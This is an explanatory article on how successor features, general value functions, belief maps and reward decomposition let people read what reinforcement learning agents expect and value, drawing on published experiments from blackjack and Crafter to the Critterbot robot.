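# Successor features and general value functions: can an agent's predictions be read as what it expects and values?

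## What do value functions, successor features and general value functions predict?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns how to act from a numerical reward. Many of these agents estimate how much reward will follow each available action, called the action's value, and take the action with the highest estimate. The agent needs only these values to choose, but an observer can learn very little from them. Suppose a delivery robot values one road at 2.2 and another at 1.4. It will take the first road, but an observer can't tell from the values whether it expects more parcels there, smoother ground or a shorter trip.

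Successor features and general value functions replace the value function's one number with many predictions, each about a single signal, such as parcels delivered. A person might hope to read what the agent expects from these predictions, and what it values from the weights on the signals. Both methods were developed for purposes other than explanation. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) wanted agents to reuse what they had learned when the task changed. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) wanted a robot to build up knowledge of the world from thousands of its own sensor readings, without human labels.

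### Value as a single forecast

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state. The probabilities of each new state, called the dynamics, depend only on s and a. Every move brings a reward r, which can be negative. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, π.

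Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35 of its face value. Sutton and colleagues offer another way to think of it: the sum behaves as if the world might end after each step with probability 1 − γ. The discounted total is the return, and the action value Q is the average return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

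Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. The state value V(s) is the same average when π also picks the first action. Because the sum from the second step onwards is itself a discounted return, Q satisfies the Bellman equation, in which s₁ is the next state and a₁ the action that π takes there:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γQ(s₁, a₁)]

An agent can learn Q from experience by nudging its current estimate towards the right-hand side after each move. This is the temporal-difference update, with a small step size η:

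Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r₁ + γQ(s₁, a₁) − Q(s, a)]

If the stored value is 2.0, the reward is 0 and the next value is 2.5, then at γ = 0.9 the target is 2.25, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 2.025. Once the estimates are good, the agent can switch to the action with the highest Q in each state. A classic result of Richard Bellman's guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Q values are predictions about one particular policy, so the correct value of an action can change when the agent's later behaviour changes.

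*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey that spans machine learning and neuroscience, contrasts value functions with models. An agent with a model of the dynamics can simulate futures and answer almost any question about them, given enough computing time. An agent that stores Q has the answer to only one question, but can use it immediately. When the reward changes, the stored values go out of date across the state space, and the agent has to relearn them even though the dynamics are the same.

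### From reward to visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed storing the answer to a different question: which states will the agent visit, and how soon? The successor representation, or SR, is a table M with an entry for every pair of states. M(s, x) is the expected discounted number of future visits to x for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

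M(s, x) = E[1{s₁ = x} + γ1{s₂ = x} + γ²1{s₃ = x} + …]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The table contains no rewards. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies each entry M(s, x) by the reward in state x and adds up the results, V(s) = Σₓ M(s, x)R(x). If the reward function changes, the agent can repeat the sum with the same table. The table also obeys a Bellman equation, with the indicator for state x in place of the reward, so temporal-difference learning works on it unchanged.

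*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a technical overview of the field, illustrates the entries with a small maze in which the agent starts in state 13. Under a random policy, the entry for the neighbouring state 14 is 5.97, because the agent often returns to it, while the entry for the more distant state 12 is only 0.16. Under the optimal policy, the entry for state 14 drops to 1.0, because the agent passes through it once, on the first step, and moves on towards the goal. The entry for state 12, which lies on the route, rises to 0.66. The maze, starting point and discount are the same in both cases, so the entries depend on the policy as well as the maze.

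*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) includes the present state in the count, while Carvalho and colleagues, like Murphy, start with the next one. Either way, the entries in a row add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, so each row shows how the policy divides a fixed total of discounted time among the states.

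The SR suits a maze with a few dozen squares. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice, which would make a table of visits to each state useless.

### From visits to features

Barreto and colleagues solved this by counting features instead of states. Let φ be a short list of numbers that describes one step of experience, and suppose that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of those numbers, r = φ·w. The vector w holds the reward weights, one for each feature. Substituting this into the definition of Q gives

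Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The middle step works because w is constant, so it can come out of the sum. The term left in the brackets is ψ, the successor features, which give the expected discounted total of each feature after taking a and then following π. The dynamics and the policy now enter only through ψ, and w specifies what the task rewards. The SR is a special case, with one feature for every possible transition that equals 1 when the transition occurs and 0 otherwise. As with the SR, the agent can learn ψ by temporal differences, with φ in place of the reward.

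Barreto and colleagues motivate the split with an animal for which water matters more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry. A change in its needs alters w but not the route to the river. They also describe a firm whose production line stays fixed while the prices of its goods change. In such cases, the agent recomputes the value of its policy by substituting the new w, with no further learning.

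The method works only for rewards that some choice of w can produce, which are called the span of the features. If φ records only parcels and rough ground, no choice of w can express a penalty for noise. The method also recomputes the value of an existing policy under a new reward without finding the best policy for that reward, which *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the main limitations of successor features. Generalized policy improvement, a rule for choosing actions by comparing several stored policies, reduces this limitation but does not remove it.

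The algebra places almost no restriction on the features φ, which is a weakness for someone trying to interpret the agent. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a single reward can always be split trivially, by using the reward itself as the only feature and setting w = 1. ψ then equals Q, so the split adds no information. Different features can also yield the same values, so the values don't determine which features to use. The formula Q = ψ·w helps a person understand the agent only if the features mean something to that person.

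### Any signal, any policy, any horizon

Successor features still tie every prediction to one policy and one discount. Sutton and colleagues had already dropped that restriction. They treat a value function as the exact answer to the question of what the return would be from each state and action if the agent followed policy π. They then extend this idea to a general value function (GVF), which is the expected discounted sum of any signal, under any policy, with any discount. The signal is called the cumulant, and it need not be a reward in the agent's actual task.

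One of their examples is a game in which the player scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, at the end. The ordinary value function predicts that score. A second GVF with a cumulant of 1 per move, no bonus at the end and no discounting before the end predicts how many more moves the game will last. Discounts may also depend on the state, which lets a prediction stop at a chosen event. For the runner in a race the natural stopping point is the finishing line; for the runner's spouse it may be the moment the runner gets home for dinner. (The 2011 definition lists a separate reward for the moment of stopping. Murphy's version leaves it out and keeps the cumulant, the policy and the discount.)

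All the predictions described so far fit this form.

| Prediction | Cumulant | Policy and discount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | The reward | The π and γ of the task |
| SR entry for state x | 1 on a visit to x, otherwise 0 | One π and γ for the whole table |
| Component i of ψ | The feature φᵢ | One π and γ for the whole vector |
| Moves left in a game | 1 per move | Any π; γ = 1 until the game ends, then 0 |

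The components of ψ, once weighted, add up to Q because they all describe the same future under the same policy and discount. GVFs can differ in policy or horizon. When they do, no weighted sum of them need equal the value of anything the agent will do, even if each prediction is accurate.

Sutton and colleagues also use this to define a prediction's accuracy as how closely the learned estimate matches the true GVF, for instance in average squared error. They concede that one can rarely measure this error exactly in practice. Still, the definition gives the estimate a definite meaning even when the estimate is poor, much as an inaccurate forecast of rain is still a forecast of rain.

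### A courier with two features

Take the delivery robot again, and call its two roads a and b. It has two features, φ = (parcels delivered, rough ground crossed), and for its current policy it has learned

ψ(a) = (3, 4) and ψ(b) = (2, 3), with w = (1, −0.2).

The values are then Q(a) = 3 × 1 + 4 × (−0.2) = 2.2 and Q(b) = 2 × 1 + 3 × (−0.2) = 1.4. Road a's lead of 0.8 is made up of one more predicted parcel, worth +1.0, and one more predicted unit of rough ground, worth −0.2. So the robot takes road a for the extra parcel, despite the extra rough ground.

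*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shows such differences as a bar chart, with one bar for each type of reward. When there are many bars, it keeps only the smallest set of favourable ones that together outweigh all the unfavourable ones. For the courier, that set contains only parcels. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) calls an explanation sound when its weighted parts add up exactly to the gap between the two values. A linear formula such as ψ·w always meets this condition.

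The 3 for parcels is a discounted count, not the number of parcels delivered. At γ = 0.9, it could mean three parcels on the first step or an average of between eight and nine on the eleventh. The predictions also depend on the robot's policy. Suppose the owner changes the weight on rough ground from −0.2 to −2. Then Q(a) = −5 and Q(b) = −4, so the robot switches to road b with no relearning (the two roads tie at a weight of −1). But the rough-ground predictions, 4 for road a and 3 for road b, are still for a robot that follows its old policy after this first choice. If the robot now avoids rough ground at every later turning, it will probably cross less of it than either figure predicts.

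### Readable and faithful

The courier's numbers give a true account of its choice only if they are both readable and faithful. A number is readable if a person can correctly say what it stands for. It is faithful if the agent uses it to compute its choice, so that changing the number would change the choice as the explanation implies.

The pair resembles a distinction from research on language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing ones, but they may have nothing to do with how the model decided. Readability is stricter than plausibility because it requires the person to be right about the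 number, not just convinced.

The courier as described passes the faithfulness test, which can be checked by changing a prediction. If the predicted rough ground on road a is raised from 4 to anything above 8 and nothing else changes, Q(a) falls below road b's 1.4, so the robot takes road b. Suppose a second robot chooses by an ordinary value network with a single output per road. An engineer trains two GVFs beside it, for parcels and for rough ground, and shows their predictions on a screen. These may be perfectly accurate, with the same values of 3, 4, 2 and 3, and anyone can read them. But if the engineer set the rough ground on road a to 50, the robot would still take that road, because the displayed predictions don't affect its choice. Its network might favour road a because of a visual detail that happened to accompany high reward in training. Lin and colleagues object to using GVFs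 as explanations for this reason, that the agent may not consider them at all. They instead build the GVFs into the agent, so that it can compute action values only through them.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found an example of the opposite failure, which is less obvious. They trained several agents in a grid world with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. One agent used hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which learns a separate value for each type of reward, adds the values up and takes the action with the highest total. The components directly determine the choice, so they are faithful. In the cell directly below the large treasure, the correct move is up, which collects the treasure and ends the episode. The HRA agent instead moved right, into a wall, and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out.

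This happened because HRA learns each component as though the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. An agent pursuing only gold could bump into the wall and still fetch the gold afterwards, so the gold value was high for every action except up. An agent pursuing only treasure could also bump into the wall and take the treasure a step later, so the treasure value was much the same for all four actions. The total therefore favoured any move that delayed the ending. The actual agent collected no gold, so it would have been badly wrong to read the gold value as the amount it was about to collect. In GVF terms, the label specified the cumulant but not the policy the prediction assumed, which was to pursue gold alone.

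Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this with a small change to the update. Each component learns what will follow if the agent takes the action with the highest total value, rather than the action that is best for that component. They prove that the components converge to the correct values for the optimal policy when the agent stores its values in a table. In the grid world, the neural-network version ended with almost no deviation from the true component values, while HRA's deviation stayed large.

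Neither test always has a yes-or-no result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns verbal descriptions of what goes on inside language models, follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and argues that only intervention can establish it. Readability is a claim about people, so sensible labels are not enough to establish it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson et al. (2019) tested how well 124 participants understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw clearly named bars for the predicted types of reward, some saw saliency maps (pictures of where the agent's attention lay), some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

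The 3 can be a readable and faithful record of what the courier expected when it chose, even if the courier was wrong about the parcels on road a.

All of these cases rest on features that somebody picked and named. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint* gives this as the other main limitation of successor features, since a list drawn up in advance can miss important aspects of the environment. The agent can instead learn φ from data, which Barreto and colleagues already allowed for, but learned features have no names. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also warns that training features with a temporal-difference loss may make the representation collapse. For example, if φ is zero everywhere, then ψ = 0 satisfies the Bellman equation but predicts nothing. Methods exist to prevent collapse, but they don't give the features a meaning. When the features are named, as with parcels and rough ground, it is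 fairly clear what a person gains from seeing many numbers instead of one, but it is harder to say how much of that gain remains when the agent has chosen the features itself.

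## Can an agent's reasons be recovered from its value estimate alone?

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an observer cannot, in general, work backwards from an ordinary value function to the future that the agent expects. If an observer could, nobody would need successor features or GVFs for explanation, which require someone to choose the signals and the agent to learn a prediction for each one. The paper's counterexample is a tiny decision process with two routes.

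### Two routes with the same value

An episode starts in state s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, both with no reward. In s₁, a₀ earns 2 and a₁ earns 1. In s₂, these rewards are swapped. The episode then ends. Without discounting, Q(s₀, a₀) and Q(s₀, a₁) are both 2, so an observer who knows only that s₀ is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent will take. A program also couldn't learn to predict the route from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values, since two agents with identical values may take different routes.

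Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can be guaranteed to recover what a value-based agent expects. The example supports a narrower claim, because it needs two optimal policies that tie exactly and an observer who sees only values. If the upper route yielded 2.01, an observer who knew the layout could trace the agent's path by following the highest Q-value from state to state.

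An observer who doesn't know the layout has a different problem, which remains even without tied policies. In a maze with one rewarded goal, the best possible value of a square is γ raised to the power of its distance from the goal. The values show whether a step brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, worked out when an observer can recover the layout after all, given the agent's Q values, its policies and the reward functions it trained on. They start from the Bellman equation:

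Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′)[r(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′) is the probability of reaching each one. The observer knows everything in this equation except the probabilities. In a deterministic world, each action leads to only one next state, so the observer can look for the state whose r + γV equals Q. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic world, a single reward function is enough to identify that state, for almost every choice of rewards. The exceptions involve coincidences, as in the example of the two routes, where s₁ and s₂ are both worth exactly 2.

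The problem is harder when transitions are random. Suppose an action can lead to three states, for which r + γV is 0, 2 and 4. A Q of 2 could mean that the agent always reaches the second state, or that it reaches the first and third half the time each. A second reward function can distinguish these cases. If r + γV for the same states is 1, 0 and 1 under that function, the second Q is 0 in the first case and 1 in the other. In general, having as many reward functions as states is enough, again for almost every choice of reward functions. Extra policies or discount factors cannot replace the extra reward functions. Letcher and colleagues construct worlds with as few as four states in which the Q values under one reward function, even for every policy and every discount factor, do not determine the dynamics.

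The experiments gave better results than the theory guarantees. An agent learned to control Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, by training on only four goals, all fingertip positions. Its value estimates were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the dynamics extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model came close to the best possible return, even when the goal was to reach a certain velocity, which the agent had never practised.

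An ordinary value function can therefore hold far more information about the world than the two-route example suggests. But the observer recovers rules for single steps, which Letcher and colleagues describe as one possible belief that fits the agent's values. The agent does not use these rules when it acts. The observer still has to simulate the agent's policy with them to predict which future it is heading for.

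### What a simulation can miss

An observer with a simulator can run the policy from a given state and record what happens. This run, called a rollout, shows what the agent will do. Lin and colleagues object that simulating when someone wants an explanation can take a lot of computation or be impossible. A rollout can also differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues list several causes, among them chance, differences between the training and test environments, biases in the learning rule, and replay buffers, which store past experience for an agent to train on repeatedly.

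One example is a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A rollout would show it stopping early but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

The strategy-game agent that Anderson et al. showed to their participants had a similar fault. It learned by SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves, some of which attacked friendly units. Exploration stopped after training, and the agent then appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. But its values still included heavy penalties for attacking them, even its values for many actions that attacked enemies. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't solve this, because explanations need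 accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

### Keeping a record during training

Yau and colleagues propose that the agent keep a second table while it learns, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map H(s, a) holds the expected discounted number of visits to every state–action pair, including the present one. It is a successor representation extended to actions. The agent updates it alongside Q-learning, a standard algorithm that moves Q towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, a*:

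Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a*)]

H(s, a) ← (1 − η)H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else. Both updates use the same step size η and the same a*, which comes from Q.

If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, then multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by the reward for that pair and adding up the results gives Q(s, a) after every update. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are zero. Suppose the equality holds before some update. Weighting the new H by the rewards turns (1 − η)H(s, a) into (1 − η)Q(s, a), 1(s, a) into r, and γH(s′, a*) into γQ(s′, a*). Together these make up the new Q, so the equality still holds after the update.

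If the agent in the two-route example follows the upper route twice with η = 0.5, the first pass sets Q(s₁, a₀) to 1. The map for (s₁, a₀) then holds half a visit to that pair, whose reward is 2. The second pass raises Q(s₀, a₀) to 0.5, and the map for (s₀, a₀) now holds a quarter of a visit to (s₁, a₀), which is also worth 0.5. The two values are equal but still far from correct, so the map accounts for the agent's estimate even when the estimate is wrong. With more training, the map for a₀ at s₀ approaches one visit to (s₁, a₀), and the map for a₁ approaches one visit to (s₂, a₁). An observer can then see what the agent expects after each action, but not which action it will pick, because that depends on how it breaks ties.

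The equality is a weaker check than it looks because most states in most tasks carry no reward, so their entries could hold any number without changing the total. The entries are trustworthy because the map went through the same updates as Q from the beginning. An engineer could train a new successor representation for the finished policy, but it would describe what the policy does and leave out the history that produced the agent's values.

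The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. The networks start from random weights, so the equality fails before the first update. The induction step also fails, because Q and H have separate networks, and an update that corrects the output for one state also shifts the outputs for others, by different amounts in each network. Yau and colleagues still found the deep versions informative, but they warn that such a map could show an intention the agent does not have.

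They tested the method on three standard tasks. For a blackjack hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map showed that the agent intended to keep drawing until it reached a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the map was more spread out than the rollout. The simulator is deterministic, but the agent saw its state only in coarse bins, so it had learned to expect a range of futures. In a taxi task, the map at first overlaid several possible routes, then narrowed to a single shortest path as the journey went on. Comparing the maps for the two best actions in one state revealed value ambiguity, since the actions led to different but equally good routes.

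The belief map is not faithful in the strict sense, because the agent chooses actions using Q and never uses H. In the tabular case, however, the map is exactly tied to the Q-values the agent does use, unlike a prediction trained separately for display. A more practical weakness is the map's size, since a full map for the taxi task, with its 500 states and six actions, would have nine million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess, which would turn the map into successor features with named features φ.

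### Dividing the value by type of reward

A belief map shows which states contribute to a value, and the reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues shows which types of reward do. In terms of successor features, the features are the reward types and every weight is 1.

Suppose the courier's preferred road is better by 5 for parcels, 3 for tips and 1 for speed, but worse by 4 for rough ground and 2 for noise. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages is parcels and tips, with 8 against 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this set the minimal sufficient explanation. The explanation also lists a set of disadvantages to show why both advantages are necessary. Without tips, the smaller of the two, only the 5 for parcels would remain, and the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 5 is rough ground and noise together. The explanation omits speed because the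 preference holds without it.

These comparisons exposed faults that would not have been visible in a single value. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft safely, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the preferences of an agent close to the ground came almost entirely from shaping rewards, the extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, in this case for low speed and being near the landing pad. They had expected the agent to be concerned mostly with not crashing. In another agent they found large positive predictions for penalties, which can only be negative. They traced the error to the optimiser, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, in which one part of the agent chooses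 actions and another estimates their value, and uses it to diagnose agents while they are being designed.

Reward decomposition can only provide reasons that appear in the reward. If a strategy game gives a reward of 1 for a win and nothing else, the decomposition has only one component.

### Building the predictions into the agent

The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model of Lin and colleagues removes this restriction. A person chooses features that seem meaningful, whether or not they carry reward, and a network learns a GVF for each. A second network, the combining function C, turns the GVFs into an action value:

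Q(s, a) = C(GVF₁(s, a), …, GVFₙ(s, a))

The GVFs predict what will happen under the agent's policy of taking the action with the highest Q-value. This definition is circular because the policy itself depends on the GVFs.

Lin and colleagues train both networks with a variant of DQN, the deep-learning version of Q-learning. The agent stores each move with its reward and feature values, and learns from random batches of stored moves. For each one, it uses slowly updated copies of the networks to pick the best next action. The GVF network is trained towards the observed features plus the discounted GVFs of that action, and C towards the reward plus the discounted value of that action. Errors in predicting reward adjust only C. If they also adjusted the GVF network, its outputs could drift towards whatever numbers helped to predict reward and no longer match their labels. For a version that uses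 tables, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one and the GVFs come as close as desired to their true values, provided that the features are expressive enough and the copies are updated rarely enough.

When C is a weighted sum, the arithmetic is the same as for the courier's two roads. But C may be any function that a network can learn, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. They average the sensitivity of C to each GVF along a straight line from the GVFs of the rejected action to those of the preferred one, and use that average to weight the difference in that GVF between the two actions. Suppose C multiplies two predictions, which are (3, 2) for the preferred action and (1, 1) for the rejected one, so the values are 6 and 1. Along the line, the average sensitivity is 1.5 to the first prediction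 and 2 to the second. The first prediction differs by 2 and contributes 3, and the second differs by 1 and contributes 2. The contributions add up to 5, the difference between the two values.

This division meets Lin and colleagues' standard of soundness, but so do other divisions. If the first prediction changes before the second, instead of both changing together, the first contributes 2 and the second contributes 3. The GVFs and the gap are the same, and only the path has changed. With a non-linear C, the predictions still have a definite meaning, but the share of the decision credited to each depends partly on a convention. When there are many shares, Lin and colleagues shorten the list with a minimal sufficient explanation, as in reward decomposition.

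Lin and colleagues compared ESP with ordinary DQN agents over ten training runs in each of three games. In Lunar Lander and cartpole, all the agents eventually performed about equally well. In Tug of War, a two-player strategy game built on StarCraft II, each side tries to destroy one of the other's bases. The ESP agent predicted 17 features, which recorded how much damage each type of unit did to each base and how the game ended, and its win rate consistently approached 100%. A baseline with the same architecture, but without any training on what its 17 intermediate numbers should predict, consistently failed to learn. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers were too few for it, and with 131 it did learn, though more slowly than ESP. The named predictions seem to have made learning easier in this game, although the designers had picked features closely related to winning.

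The explanations also exposed two mistakes. A cartpole agent near the right-hand end of the track correctly pushed the cart back to the left, mainly because of its position. In the mirror-image situation near the left-hand end, it also pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation showed that it was giving too much weight to the angle of the pole. Lin and colleagues presume that it had rarely visited that side in training. In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had 1,500 minerals to spend and a large attack coming in the bottom lane, but it bought only one building there and lost. Its GVFs correctly predicted that buying more would defend the lane, but the agent gave more weight to damaging the enemy in the top lane, probably because its training opponent had never beaten it with an attack like the one in the bottom lane. Neither a single value nor a list of predictions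 would have shown that the agent had weighted a correct prediction badly.

### What people learn from the explanations

Lin and colleagues found these mistakes themselves. They left a user study to future work, so their results don't show whether other people would read the bars correctly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts only 55 papers with a user study among 238 on the subject.

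Studies of similar explanations suggest that people learn more from them about what an agent prefers than about what it will do next. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked participants to judge which types of reward mattered more to agents that played Pacman or drove on a highway. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both settings. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour did not improve them further overall, though it helped on the highway when the difference between two rewards was small.

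Anderson et al. also asked participants to predict the agent's move before each of 14 decisions, and no group got better with practice. At one decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. At three others, the participants who had seen both bars and saliency maps did worst and those who had seen no explanation did best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Even so, the bars were useful for finding faults. All eight participants who noticed the agent's exaggerated aversion to attacking its friends had seen the bars.

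In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested a version of the common idea that people explain things by saying why one thing happened instead of another. Participants used a decision tree to predict an agent's moves in a maze. Some trees described the whole policy, while others described only where it differed from a simple policy that the participants had memorised. The contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were much smaller, and people were slower with them when both trees were large. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the other policy in mind took effort. They excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at such tasks. The study shows that a contrast is not automatically easier to follow,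 but it contrasted whole policies, so it doesn't show that contrasting two actions, as ESP does, would fail. All the participants were onlookers, and people who work alongside an agent may use its predictions differently.

### Questioning an ordinary critic

ESP and belief maps both require changes to training. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) wanted to see how much they could learn from an agent trained in the usual way. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate V. The agent played Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft. It earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

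Naderi and colleagues changed one detail of what the critic sees, kept the rest fixed, and checked whether its values followed the order implied by the game's rules. A visible diamond, for instance, is useful only if the agent carries an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 situations from just before the agent collected its first diamond, and compared the critic's values with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The combination of both had the highest value in 95.6% of them. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would not be expected to make the diamond's value depend on the pickaxe. The corresponding figure for iron and a stone pickaxe was 87.7%, and in 99.3% of cases the critic assigned a higher value to a ripe plant than to an unripe one. In a little over 80% of cases, nearby water or food added most to the value when the agent was both in poor health and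 short of that resource.

They also found that the critic used the agent's inventory as a shortcut for judging how far the game had progressed, and therefore how much reward was left. Giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the value of both early and late scenes in 89.1% of episodes. With few achievements left and its food or water running out, the agent had little reward to gain and could still lose health. In 69% of episodes, it ended the game by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. The critic's value was negative just before about 72% of these deaths, so expected losses can't explain all of them. The behaviour disappeared when Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying.

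This goes well beyond what the two-route example suggests, because Naderi and colleagues had more than a single number to work with. They could run the critic on thousands of altered scenes, and they knew the rules of the game. The method depends on knowing those rules, since it can confirm a guess about what the critic has learned but doesn't produce a list of what the agent expects. It worked less well for stone, which is so common that it is difficult to remove cleanly. The shortcut also interfered, as the critic usually gave a lower value to scenes with stone and the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it than to scenes with stone but no pickaxe. The main results also come from a single training run.

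Altering the scene doesn't resolve a tie either. If someone blocked one of Yau and colleagues' two routes, an accurate critic would still put the value of the start at 2, because the agent could take the other, and the observer still wouldn't know which one it had been going to take. The critic also affects the agent's choices only indirectly. In PPO, it shapes the policy during training, but the policy network then chooses actions without using it. Naderi and colleagues themselves list the critic's single-number output as one of its main limitations, and suggest replacing it with a structured vector that could capture separate parts of what the agent observes.

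## What does a bank of general value functions tell a person about an agent's expectations?

In 2011, Sutton and colleagues presented Horde, a bank of GVFs that all learn at once from a robot's stream of experience. Its predictions form something close to Naderi and colleagues' structured vector. An engineer writes down what each GVF predicts before it starts to learn, so anyone can look up what a number in the bank is meant to stand for. It is surprisingly hard to check whether the number is a good estimate of that quantity.

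### Many learners, one stream of experience

Each of Horde's learners, called demons, has question functions and answer functions. The question functions, chiefly the cumulant, policy and discount, define the demon's GVF. The answer functions affect how well the demon learns to predict that GVF, and they consist of the input features, the robot's behaviour while it collects data, and a setting for how far each error spreads back to earlier steps. Two demons with the same question functions have the same correct prediction, but their actual predictions can differ if their answer functions differ.

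Most demons learn about policies that the robot isn't following. A robot that moves at random will rarely drive forward all the way to a wall, so a demon that needed complete examples would learn very slowly. Off-policy learning lets it use the short stretches when the robot happens to act as the demon's policy would. The demon weights each update by the probability of the latest action under its own policy divided by the probability under the robot's actual behaviour. If the robot drives forward a fifth of the time and the demon's policy always does, this ratio is 5 after a forward step and 0 after any other. A single forward step can train every demon whose policy might have taken it. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable in this setting, so Sutton and colleagues used a variant with a second set of weights that corrects the updates.

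Horde ran on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the state of its motors. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. Its predictions were accurate on carpet. They became accurate again after the experimenters suspended the robot in the air, and again after they moved it to a wooden floor.

Other demons, called control demons, learned how to act, each taking whichever action its own estimate ranked highest. During 100,000 steps of random spinning, a little under three hours, eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all came close to the best possible result. Learning one policy by practising it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in turn would have taken twice as many steps. Another control demon learned from a recording of 8.5 hours of random wandering.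 When it was given control of the robot facing away from a lamp, the robot typically turned at once and drove towards the light.

### From thousands of predictions to a thousand policies

People and animals constantly make small predictions about what they will sense next, such as the next note of a tune. Psychologists call this nexting. Modayil, White and Sutton reproduced it on a robot called the Critterbot in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011). The robot followed the wall of a two-metre pen, passing a lamp about every 40 seconds, while a laptop updated 2,160 predictions ten times a second. The predictions covered all 53 sensors and 487 of the robot's input features, each at horizons of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. Each round of updates took 55 of the available 100 milliseconds.

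The 8-second prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left. Most of the learning happened in the first 30 minutes. After a few hours, the error for this sensor was almost as low as with the best possible weights, which Modayil and colleagues computed afterwards from the whole recording. All 2,160 predictions were about the policy the robot was following, so a person could read them as what the robot expected to sense.

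White, Modayil and Sutton (2018), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, added more policies. They trained 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three horizons and five policies, such as continuously rotating clockwise. To check the predictions, they interrupted the robot about every five seconds and made it follow one of the five policies for five seconds. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in what happened next, but the tests took up half of the 7.3-hour experiment.

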